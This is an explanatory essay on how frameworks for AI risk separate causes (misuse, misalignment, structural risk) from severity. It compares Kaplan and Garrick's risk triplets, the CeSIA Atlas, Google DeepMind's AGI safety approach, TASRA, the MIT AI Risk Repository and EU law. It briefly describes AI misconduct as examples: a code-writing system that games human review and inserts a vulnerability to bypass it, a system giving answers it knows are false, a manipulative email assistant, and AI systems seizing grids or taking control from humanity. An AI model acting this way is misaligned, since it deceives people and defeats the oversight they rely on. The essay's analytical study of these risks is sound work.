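# Causes and severity in the analysis of risks from advanced AI

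## What does it mean to separate the cause of an AI risk from its severity?

The analysis of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how AI systems could contribute to harm, how likely the harm is and how much damage it would do. The harms range from fraud using a faked kidnapping to human extinction, and researchers, governments and AI companies have developed many schemes to organize them. The questions of what causes a harm and how severe it is recur in these schemes.

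Writers usually sort the causes of AI risk into some version of three categories. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In misalignment, an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Structural risk, which many writers call systemic risk, covers harm that arises from the interaction of many people and systems, with no single one at fault. Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, including how many people it would affect and whether they could recover. Separating cause from severity means judging each on its own evidence, without assuming that a harm is small because it comes from misuse or vast because it comes from misalignment.

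### Hazard, event and harm

The basic terms of risk analysis predate concerns about AI. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), a textbook by Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, uses the example of a wet floor. The floor is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, even when nobody is there. The event is a visitor slipping on it, and the harm is the visitor's broken wrist. Likelihood is the probability or frequency of such a harm over a stated period, and severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. The sequence from hazard through event to harm is called a risk pathway.

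Likelihood and severity depend on different facts. A wet floor is more likely to hurt someone when more people walk across it or when it stays wet for longer. The same fall does more damage on marble than on carpet, and it injures a visitor with brittle bones more seriously. A warning sign reduces the likelihood of a fall but not its severity.

Hazard is also different from risk. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of an ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. The risk is great in a rowboat but small in a large liner. For AI, a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen establishes a hazard, but the size of the risk depends on who can use the model and what obstacles they face. Hendrycks similarly warns that a system's ability to seize critical infrastructure does not make the risk high unless the system is also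 likely to try.

### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick hold that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three things. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ a measure of the damage. The risk is the set of all such answers:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

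The table below puts the wet floor example in this form and adds a prankster. The probabilities are invented and cover one year in one entrance hall.

| Scenario (s) | Probability (p) | Damage (x), in days of work lost | Probability of damage at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaner leaves the floor wet; a visitor bruises a knee | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1111 |
| A cleaner leaves the floor wet; a visitor breaks a wrist | 0.01 | 30 | 0.0111 |
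| A prankster pours oil on the floor; a visitor breaks a wrist | 0.001 | 30 | 0.0111 |
| A prankster pours oil on the floor; a visitor suffers a head injury | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

For each scenario, the last column adds up the probabilities of all scenarios that are at least as bad. Plotting these totals against damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. They prefer the curve to the common formula "probability times consequence". In the table, that formula gives 0.1 lost days for both the bruised knee (0.1 × 1) and the head injury (0.0001 × 1,000), but few people responsible for the building would consider the two risks equal. Kaplan and Garrick therefore say that risk is probability *and* consequence, and that a single number is not enough to express it.

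Two refinements matter for what follows. Damage may need several numbers at once, for instance lives and property, in which case x becomes a vector. And no list of scenarios is ever complete, so Kaplan and Garrick add one more row for everything the analyst has not thought of, with a probability of its own. (Anyone making a list of the ways in which AI could go wrong would be wise to keep that row.)

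The cause is part of the scenario, not a separate entry among the three. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) describes a scenario as a departure from the plan. In the entrance hall, the plan is that visitors walk across and nothing happens. An initiating event, such as the cleaner leaving water behind, starts the departure, and the story then branches according to what happens next, until each branch reaches an end state. Engineers call the diagram of these branches an event tree. Branches from different trees can arrive at the same end state. An analyst can also start from that end state and trace back every route that leads to it, and the diagram of those routes is called a fault tree.

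In the table, the cleaner's wet floor leads to a bruise or a broken wrist, and a broken wrist can come from the cleaner or the prankster. An analyst can sort the rows by who made the floor slippery or by the damage, using either column without the other. Cause and consequence can therefore be studied separately, but they are not statistically independent. About one in eleven of the prankster's scenarios, weighted by probability, ends in a head injury, while none of the cleaner's does. Knowing the cause can tell an analyst a good deal about severity, but only if the analyst also knows the probabilities.

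### Why a risk occurs and how bad it can get

The AI Safety Atlas, a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), applies the same division to AI. In its chapter on risk, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) ask why a risk occurs and how bad it can get.

Grey and Segerie divide causes according to who or what bears primary responsibility. In misuse, a person is primarily responsible, and the AI system may work exactly as its designers intended. In misalignment, the system is primarily responsible because it does harm despite good human intentions, perhaps because its developers specified the objective badly or because training produced a goal that nobody chose. Their third category, systemic risk, is the structural risk defined above. Responsibility is spread over many actors, as in the 2008 financial crisis, which Grey and Segerie trace to many banks making individually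 reasonable decisions that together threatened the whole system.

Grey and Segerie divide risks by responsibility because doing so helps to find the points where somebody could intervene. If the source is a person with bad intentions, one can try to keep the tool out of that person's hands. Restricting access doesn't fix a system whose own goals are wrong, and correcting each system's goals doesn't prevent a crisis that arises between systems that all behave as intended. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that risks could be divided in other ways, for example by whether a harm arises during development or after release.

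They sort risks into three levels of severity to set priorities. Individual and local risks affect particular people or communities, and include crashes of self-driving cars and biased hiring software. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, held more than 1,000 cases of actual or near harm when they wrote. Catastrophic risks affect roughly 10% of the world's population and spread widely, but recovery is possible. Existential risks are those from which humanity could never recover its full potential, because of extinction or a permanent loss of control over its future.

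Outside both divisions stand the amplifiers, conditions such as competitive pressure that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe.

Grey and Segerie warn that the causes overlap and that most real risks combine several of them. For example, a malicious person can corrupt a system's training and so make it misaligned, and pressure to release quickly can leave misalignment undetected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same warning about its own three categories: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks.

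One of Grey and Segerie's own cases is hard to classify. While training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI's researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, the score that training pushes a model to increase. The resulting model wrote fluent text that was as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Grey and Segerie classify this as an accident, and they count accidents among the amplifiers. But a system that optimises for the opposite of what its developers wanted also fits the definition of misalignment. The classification depends on whether the analyst looks at the coding error or at the objective the model acquired.

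Kaplan and Garrick ask for scenario categories that exclude one another, so that no event appears in more than one. The Atlas's causes overlap, so adding a probability for "misuse" to a probability for "misalignment" would count some events twice.

### Three causes against three levels of severity

Combining each cause with each level of severity gives nine cells. Most of the examples below come from Grey and Segerie's chapter. The example of the misaligned trading system adapts a case of local damage in CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, an earlier version of that chapter, and the example of the seizure of infrastructure builds on Hendrycks.

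| Cause | Individual or local harm | Catastrophic harm | Existential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal uses a deepfake to stage a false kidnapping and demand money | A group designs a pathogen with AI help and starts a pandemic from which the world eventually recovers | A regime uses AI surveillance and enforcement to make a worldwide dictatorship permanent |
| Misalignment | A trading system built to maximise profit learns to manipulate a market and sets off a local economic crisis | A system with an unintended goal seizes power grids on several continents before people regain control | Advanced systems with unintended goals take control from humanity for good, or cause its extinction |
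| Structural risk | Trading algorithms react to one another and share prices collapse for minutes, as in the flash crash of 2010 | Automation removes jobs across whole economies faster than new work appears, and political upheaval follows | Institutions everywhere come to rely on AI systems that carry today's values, and no later generation can change them |

The kidnapping scams and the flash crash have happened. The other seven cells hold scenarios.

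Some placements in the table need defending. The flash crash counts as local, even though it erased about a trillion dollars in market value, because people restored stability quickly and the damage stayed within the financial markets. Grey and Segerie also treat it as a small-scale example. Mass unemployment is harder to place. It belongs in the middle column if "catastrophic" means *affecting* a tenth of humanity, as in the 2025 chapter. In CeSIA's earlier version, the word meant threatening the *survival* of at least a tenth, which would exclude many cases of mass unemployment. The boundaries between columns are therefore less sharp than the table suggests, but the middle column would still have other entries if mass unemployment moved to the left.

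Every cell in the misuse row involves intent to do harm. From left to right, the AI system makes people with that intent more powerful, more people are within reach, and the result is harder to undo. The structural row covers a similar range of severity without any ill intent. The same process, in which organisations adopt automated systems because each finds them useful, can lead to an afternoon of turmoil on the stock exchange or to a world whose moral views can no longer develop. Grey and Segerie illustrate the second outcome by imagining AI systems trained in the 1960s, whose moral defects many people of the time would not have noticed.

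In the existential column, the outcomes are more alike than the causes. In each cell, humanity has lost the ability to change course or has ceased to exist. The dictator wanted this outcome, the developers of the misaligned system did not, and in the structural case every system may have worked as designed. CeSIA says that global catastrophic and existential threats can come from misuse, misalignment or systemic factors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also lists malicious people, misaligned systems and plain system failure as ways that dangerous AI capabilities could lead to mass harm.

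The grid leaves out probability. It pairs scenarios with consequences, and Kaplan and Garrick call a set of such pairs, {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, a hazard rather than a risk. A filled cell shows that somebody can describe a pathway of that kind, but it gives no reason to think the pathway is likely. The nine cells are drawn the same size but may differ enormously in probability.

### Two errors about severity

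Even without probabilities, the grid rules out some bad inferences. One is that misuse is minor by nature. People may infer this because the misuse on record includes a great deal of fraud and deception, which looks like ordinary crime with better tools when compared with the loss of human control. But those cases belong in the left-hand cell of the misuse row. They involve only the systems available so far, so they don't establish how severe misuse of later systems could be.

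Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI agents with general intelligence, poses catastrophic risks. They add that *aligned* AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to extinction, describes misuse as involving harmful human purposes that a system may follow accurately. If so, a system that reliably does what its user wants is safer in one respect but more dangerous if its user intends harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think methods without this drawback are possible in principle. Their argument is about systems that do not yet exist, and it cannot supply a probability, but it does give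 a reason to reject any ceiling on how bad misuse can be.

The opposite error is to treat "existential" as a synonym for misalignment. An analyst who does this may inspect each AI system for unintended goals, find none, and conclude that there is no existential risk, even though neither the permanent dictatorship nor the frozen values involves a system with unintended goals. The analyst may also fail to recognize less severe misalignment. If misalignment means extinction, then a trading program that has learned to manipulate a local market looks like a software fault, and nobody asks whether the way its developers set its objective would produce something worse in a more capable system.

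*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates cause from severity in its account of pathways, which includes misuse, organisational failure, competitive deployment and gradual disempowerment as well as misalignment. But its notation mixes the two. One variable stands for the "degree of autonomous misalignment", or how far a system has gone wrong, and its counterpart stands for the "severity of harmful human misuse", or how much damage people do with a system. These variables are not on the same scale, because the first measures a cause and the second a consequence.

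Misalignment may still be by far the most likely route to an existential outcome, and the other two cells in that column may hardly matter. But that is a claim about the missing probabilities, and it needs evidence about how often each pathway would lead to that outcome. Treating "misalignment" and "existential" as synonyms would assume the claim is true without that evidence.

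## How do frameworks decide who or what causes a harm?

Grey and Segerie attribute a harm to whoever or whatever bears primary responsibility for it. Among other writers, some compare the harm with what the developer intended, some look for the people accountable for building the system, and some ask at what stage the danger arose.

Suppose a programmer trains an AI system to break into hospital networks and encrypt patient records. He runs the system himself and demands ransoms, and it does what he built it to do. Grey and Segerie would classify this as misuse, because a person is responsible.

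### Harm against the developer's intent

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent AGI from doing severe harm. It distinguishes four risk areas, mainly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. The standard of comparison is what the developer wanted.

| Risk area | Definition | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
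| Misuse | A user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | A system gives convincing answers that it knows to be wrong |
| Mistakes | A short sequence of outputs causes harm that the developer did not intend and the system did not foresee | The real world is complex | An agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that it needs maintenance |
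| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact to cause harm, and changing one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture | AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities until humanity gradually loses control |

The boundary between misalignment and mistakes depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They call behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the system's internal activity, to detect it. An *extrinsic reason* is a factor in the system's surroundings that it has no information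 about. For example, if a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral and has no information about the funeral, it has made a mistake.

This definition counts more cases as misalignment than the everyday sense of "knowing" would suggest. Loan software that rejects applicants from minority groups counts as misaligned because some part of the model changes its assessment according to the applicant's group, though few people would say the software knows it is discriminating. The definition also covers the GPT-2 model with the reversed reward, which Grey and Segerie treat as an accident. Shah and colleagues list a wrong reward function among the intrinsic reasons, so any harm from that model's offensive text would count as misalignment, even though a typing error reversed the reward.

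Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two sources. In specification gaming, the objective or the training data reward something the designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. They illustrate both with a system that writes software and is rewarded whenever human reviewers accept and deploy its code. It learns to get code accepted rather than to write good code, and later inserts a vulnerability that lets it bypass review. Because both faults lie in the system, Shah and colleagues hold that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, at least for particular inputs. Assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks also requires examining the setting in which people use the system.

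They define structural risk less consistently. In one place it is harm that no single change to a person's behaviour, a system's alignment or its safety controls would have prevented. In another it is harm that no human or AI intends and whose cause develops slowly enough to leave plenty of time to counteract it. Correcting one trading algorithm would probably not have stopped the flash crash of 2010, but the crash lasted only minutes. It meets the second definition's condition about time only if its cause is the gradual adoption of automated trading rather than the burst of selling.

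The hospital attacker falls outside all four areas. He is both user and developer, so his use of the system cannot go against the developer's intent and is not misuse. The system also does what he intends, which rules out misalignment. A mistake requires consequences the developer did not intend, but he intended these. The harm is not structural either, because changing one person's behaviour would have prevented it.

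This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, who say that their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They acknowledge mixed cases, such as a misaligned system that persuades a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They aim to group risks that call for similar countermeasures, and they write for a developer who wants to prevent harm. A company planning its own safety work can reasonably leave out the possibility that it is itself malicious, but a government would be unwise to leave that out.

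Shah and colleagues' fuller definition of misuse also narrows the gap, because it covers people who *modify* a system to cause harm. If the hospital attacker took a model that another company had released for ordinary purposes and trained it further for his attacks, he would be a user acting against that company's intent, and the case would be misuse. Only a developer who builds a harmful system from scratch, or whose supplier has no objection, remains outside the definitions, though that could include a well-funded state laboratory.

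Shah and colleagues define mistakes but leave them out of the rest of their work because they consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They argue that ordinary safety engineering works well when no adversary is trying to defeat it. They make exceptions for AI systems that invent a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and for military uses, where competition may push people to deploy systems despite extreme stakes. They therefore use the cause of a harm to predict its severity, but they give reasons for the prediction and say where it might fail.

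### Accountability for building the system

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", classifies risks by accountability. It adapts the fault tree, starting from a society-scale harm to which AI technology has contributed. The analyst then answers up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology, stopping at the first "no", which determines the type of risk.

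| Question | Type if the answer is "no" | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading algorithms from many firms interact and cause the flash crash |
| Do the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | A company generates hate speech to test its filters, and the collection leaks |
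| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them anxious |
| Do they intend to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system although employees warn that it may be harming users |
| Are they mainly state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals adapt delivery-drone software to carry explosives |

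A "yes" to the last question gives Type 6, state weaponisation, as when an army uses armed drones for mass killing.

Because every question has only two possible answers, every societal-scale harm belongs to some type. Critch and Russell point out that this alone does not make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case. They consider a taxonomy worth having if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

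"TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" illustrates its Type 1 risks, those for which no one is uniquely accountable, with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and fully automated companies find it faster to trade with one another. Competitors that keep human workers fall behind. Eventually a group of companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing can supply one another without humans. Their objectives, which the software learned by imitating business leaders, include profit and market share but not human survival. By the time people are certain of this, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them from using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No one planned this result, and no single company could have prevented it.

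The story also shows that none of the five questions is about the goals of an AI system. Misalignment therefore has no type of its own, although Critch and Russell describe the companies' objectives as misaligned with human well-being. The production web belongs to Type 1 because responsibility is diffuse, and the email assistant belongs to Type 3 because one company made it and meant well. An analyst who wanted to find all the cases of misalignment would have to search several types.

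The hospital attacker is easier to place in Critch and Russell's taxonomy than in Shah and colleagues' scheme. If he expects his attacks to disrupt a country's health service, the tree leads to Type 5, or to Type 6 if he works for an intelligence agency. However, the tree applies only to harm at a societal scale, so Critch and Russell in effect set a minimum severity before they ask about cause. If he cripples a single hospital, the taxonomy does not cover the case.

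More oddly, the order of the questions can put a deliberate attack in Type 2, the same category as the leaked hate speech. Suppose the attacker expects to hit two or three small hospitals, but his program spreads through the national network. Because he didn't expect a major impact on society, the case is Type 2, and the later question about intent to harm is never reached. He has the same motive and code as before and differs only in how much damage he expected.

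Malicious *users* are also hard to place. For Types 2 to 6, Critch and Russell refer to the intentions of the technology's creators. The engineers who wrote the delivery-drone software expected it to deliver parcels, which would suggest Type 2 or Type 3. Critch and Russell mention the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2, but they discuss the drone with explosives under Type 5. The two treatments are consistent only if somebody who adapts a technology counts as one of its creators. Critch and Russell do provide for malicious developers, some of whom Shah and colleagues miss, but Shah and colleagues deal more clearly with malicious users.

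### When the danger arises, and where it comes from

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) sorts cases by when the danger arises and what causes it. According to *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the danger can arise before or after deployment and can have one of four causes. The three external causes are people's deliberate actions, people's mistakes and the environment. The fourth cause is internal, as when a system becomes dangerous by repeatedly improving itself. Combining the two times with the four causes gives eight pathways.

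The hospital attacker made his system dangerous on purpose before deployment. Someone who uses a finished language model to produce fake news for political gain also acts on purpose, but after deployment. We can therefore distinguish the malicious developer from the malicious user by when they acted, without considering whose intent the harm violates.

Critch and Russell object that Yampolskiy's taxonomy assumes a system's creators share a single intention. When many systems with different objectives interact, there may be no such thing as "the creator's intent". The criticism is fair for the flash crash, which nobody caused on purpose and which didn't obviously result from any one firm's mistake. An investigator would learn very little about what went wrong by assigning the crash to the environment, even though each algorithm was part of the others' environment.

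*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) instead divides risks into malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. These categories are not based on a single criterion. Malicious use refers to what people intend, the AI race to competition between companies or states, organisational risks to failings within institutions, and rogue AIs to systems that escape human control. The hospital attacker belongs under malicious use whether he built the system or borrowed it.

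This flexibility makes the categories overlap. For example, a company racing a competitor might neglect its safety checks and release a system that then escapes its control. That case fits every category except malicious use. Grey and Segerie would count the race as an amplifier rather than a cause. The list helps analysts remember where to look, but they could not use it to sort cases into separate groups.

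### Counting causes across 74 documents

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues created the MIT AI Risk Repository because so many schemes of this kind already existed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain this public database of risks taken from existing frameworks. The team's literature search found 17,288 records. Using software that learned to rank likely candidates, they screened 7,945 of these by title and abstract, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They later added 31 more that experts recommended. The 74 documents include Yampolskiy's taxonomy, *TASRA* and the overview by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. The team extracted 1,725 risks from them, counting both the categories and the subcategories in each document.

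Slattery and colleagues then adapted Yampolskiy's taxonomy to classify the risks they had collected. Over three rounds, they tried to fit a sample of risks into the taxonomy and revised it where the risks did not fit. The resulting Causal Taxonomy has three factors. They coded 1,480 of the risks (86%) with it. Most of the others lacked enough detail or did not meet their definition of a risk.

| Factor | Level | Meaning | Share of coded risks |
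|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes the risk | 42% |
| | Human | A human decision or action causes it | 38% |
| | Other | Humans and AI cause it together, or the source is unclear | 21% (20% in the supplement) |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Unintentional | It is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
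| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment | The risk occurs before people start using the system | 13% |
| | After deployment | It occurs once the system is in use | 62% |
| | Other | It occurs at both stages, or at no stated time | 25% |

These are shares of descriptions, so they do not mean that AI systems cause 42% of the harm from AI, or 42% of incidents. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its original authors had presented it and tried not to add their own interpretations. The Entity factor therefore depends heavily on how those authors phrased their sentences. For instance, Slattery and colleagues coded AI as the cause of 71% of the risks in the unfair discrimination subdomain, but they explain in their notes that people program the systems, supply the data and shape every part of the design. A coder would assign "the algorithm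 discriminates" and "the bank trained its algorithm on biased records" to different entities, even though both could describe the same event.

Slattery and colleagues propose that regulators might address risks from human decisions through training requirements, and risks from AI systems through technical standards. This proposal seems doubtful because the discrimination example suggests that many risks labelled "AI" begin with human decisions about data and design. A regulator who relied on the labels might write standards for the software and overlook the people who chose what to train it on.

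The intent factor labels a risk "intentional" if the outcome was to be expected from someone or something pursuing a goal, even without malice. An AI system that pursues its own goals at humanity's expense can therefore count as an intentional cause, and 52% of the risks in the subdomain for such systems have that label. To approximate misuse, one has to combine factors and count the risks attributed to intentional human action. These make up about 23% of the coded risks: 18% after deployment, 2% before it, and 3% at both stages or at no stated time.

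The hospital attacker would fall among the 2% if a source focused on how he trained the system, the 18% if it described the attacks, and the 3% if it covered both. Slattery and colleagues remark that human-caused risks before deployment receive minimal attention, but this may be partly because authors describe deliberate design by its later results. For example, *TASRA* has two risk types that cover people who build AI as a weapon, yet none of its risks is labeled "before deployment".

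The Repository classifies structural risk less well. Structural risk should come under "other", because no single entity is at fault, but that category also includes every risk whose source was too vague to code. The coders also did not always use "other" where one would expect. Diffusion of responsibility is the first type of risk in Critch and Russell's *TASRA*, but the Repository lists the paper's risks under humans and AI, with none under "other". Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to humans or to AI is a simplification, because many arise from the interaction of the two. They add that the frameworks they reviewed rarely theorised such interactions.

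It is not known how consistently other people would apply these labels. Slattery and colleagues did not have several people code the same risks independently and then measure their agreement, allowing for chance. Instead, one reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team when necessary. They report that two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 records in a trial, but the screeners were deciding which documents to include, not how to classify the risks in them.

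Some findings could hold even if coders disagreed about many of the risks, including the gap between the 62% of risks coded as occurring after deployment and the 13% coded as occurring before it. The gap between AI and humans as causes is much more fragile. It amounts to about 60 of the 1,480 coded risks, so a second coder who moved 30 risks from "AI" to "human" would eliminate it. It is safer to say, as Slattery and colleagues do, that the literature attributes risks to AI and to humans about equally often.

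The Repository contains no data on severity or likelihood. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it lists scenarios without their probabilities or consequences. Exposure to toxic content makes up 8% of the risks in the database, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together make up 5%. These percentages reflect what authors write about and can't be used to judge which danger is greater. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that the field would benefit from assessments of both severity and likelihood.

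### Does the second taxonomy list effects?

Slattery and colleagues say that the Causal Taxonomy covers the origins of risks and that a second classification, the Domain Taxonomy, covers their effects. If so, the Repository would separate causes from consequences for more than a thousand risks, even without measuring how severe the consequences are. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The table gives the shares Slattery and colleagues report. Its last two columns sort the subdomains into those that describe outcomes for people, other beings or the environment, and those that describe causes of such outcomes.

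| Domain | Share of risks | Share of documents | Subdomains that describe effects | Subdomains that describe causes or hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 70% | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | None |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 67% | Loss of privacy | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | 5% | 47% | False information; loss of a shared reality | None |
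| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 73% | None | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 52% | Overreliance; loss of autonomy | None |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 77% | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm | Competitive dynamics; governance failure |
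| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 78% | Mistreatment of AI systems that may be sentient | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; multi-agent risks |

Some of these placements are debatable. Overreliance, for example, is partly a cause of later harm, and "cyberattacks and weapons" includes mass harm, which is an effect. Still, by this rough sorting, slightly more than half of the risks fall in subdomains that describe causes or hazards. "AI pursuing its own goals" is misalignment, and the domain of malicious actors is misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" is a hazard in the strict sense, and Slattery and colleagues write that harm from it may come through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure.

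The treatment of false information shows how the two kinds of category get mixed up. A newspaper reader might decide against a vaccine after reading an invented story about it. If a chatbot made the story up by accident, the risk belongs to the misinformation domain, which Slattery and colleagues reserve for unintended falsehoods, but if a propagandist used the chatbot to write it, the risk belongs under malicious actors. Only the cause determines the domain, since the effect on the reader is the same in both cases.

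Their cross-tabulation of the two taxonomies confirms the overlap. In the three subdomains for malicious actors, between 72% and 81% of the risks have a human cause and between 82% and 89% are intentional. This is almost true by definition, so it is not a finding about what causes what. In the subdomain for concentration of power, by contrast, 35% of the risks are intentional, 33% are unintentional and 31% are unclear, which suggests that authors see several routes to the same result. Classifying risks by effect makes such patterns possible to find, but the Repository can show them only where a subdomain describes an effect.

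The list's history helps explain the mixture. Slattery and colleagues started from a taxonomy of risks from language models by Weidinger and colleagues (2022), which had "malicious uses" next to areas such as discrimination and misinformation. They then added categories for risks that did not fit, which most often involved system failures, security weaknesses and competition between developers. This was a sensible way to make room for everything in the database, but it did not require each new entry to be an effect. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the list more accurately as a classification of "hazards and harms", although competition between developers is neither.

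The mixture matters to anyone who starts from a consequence and wants to know what could lead to it. The Domain Taxonomy has no entry for a long power cut, for example, and the possible causes fall under several different entries. An attack on the grid by hackers belongs under cyberattacks, and sabotage by a misaligned system belongs under AI pursuing its own goals. Shah and colleagues' agent that overloads a transmission line would probably come under lack of robustness, and a chain of failures among several such agents would probably come under multi-agent risks.

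## Is "systemic" a kind of cause or a degree of harm?

Many writers call structural risk "systemic risk", but lawmakers in the European Union (EU) gave the same phrase a different meaning. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, trace the term to finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole financial system or market. Such a collapse is systemic both because it does enormous damage and because it spreads between banks that depend on one another. Writers on AI often keep only one of these meanings.

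### One attack under two definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "systemic" to describe a kind of cause. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, into three categories. Malicious use, which corresponds to misuse, includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable outputs and loss of control. Systemic risks result from "widespread deployment" across society and the economy. The report discusses two of these, effects on the labour market and effects on people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

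This definition sets no minimum severity. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues find that AI has had no effect on overall employment, though they see signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them show signs of increased loneliness. An engineered pandemic would be far worse than these harms, but it belongs under malicious use.

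The EU AI Act defines systemic risk in *Article 3*. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through products that other companies build on a model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" but left the definition of systemic risk unchanged.

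This definition specifies a hazard (the capabilities of the most advanced models) and a level of severity, but not a cause. *Recital 110*, an explanatory paragraph published with the Act, lists both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" among the sources of systemic risk. It also includes chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city". Lawmakers therefore had in mind harms well below Grey and Segerie's catastrophic level, which begins at about a tenth of the world's population.

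Suppose a small group uses a leading general-purpose model to help design a pathogen, then releases it in several European cities. Bengio and colleagues classify this as malicious use because people set out to do harm. EU law treats it as a systemic risk because an advanced model made a large effect on public health possible. The recital mentions lower barriers to developing biological weapons. The table compares this attack with three other cases.

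| Case | Category in the International AI Safety Report | Systemic risk in EU law? |
|---|---|---|
| A group uses a leading model to design a pathogen and releases it | Malicious use | Yes |
| A leading model escapes its operators' control and disables power grids | Malfunction | Yes |
| Thousands of employers replace junior writers with a leading model | Systemic risk | Only if the impact is significant and specific to the most capable models |
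| A criminal uses a leading model to cheat one pensioner | Malicious use | No, unless the same fraud could spread at scale |

The legal sense depends on the type of AI involved as well as the degree of harm. If the group had used a specialised program that could only design proteins, the attack might have killed just as many people, but it would fall outside the definition because the program is not a general-purpose model.

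Bengio and colleagues note the difference between the two senses in an easily missed footnote. A reader who knows only their sense might expect a company's assessment of "systemic risks" under the EU's Code of Practice to cover jobs, and find an analysis of weapons instead. The rest of this section uses "structural" for the kind of cause.

### The argument for a third cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk from AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes: the person who misused the technology, or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Policymakers then focus on that step too, for instance by punishing the culprit or giving engineers ethical guidelines, when they could have intervened much earlier.

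Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring about a war that many states entered for defensive reasons. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology could contribute to a disaster even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

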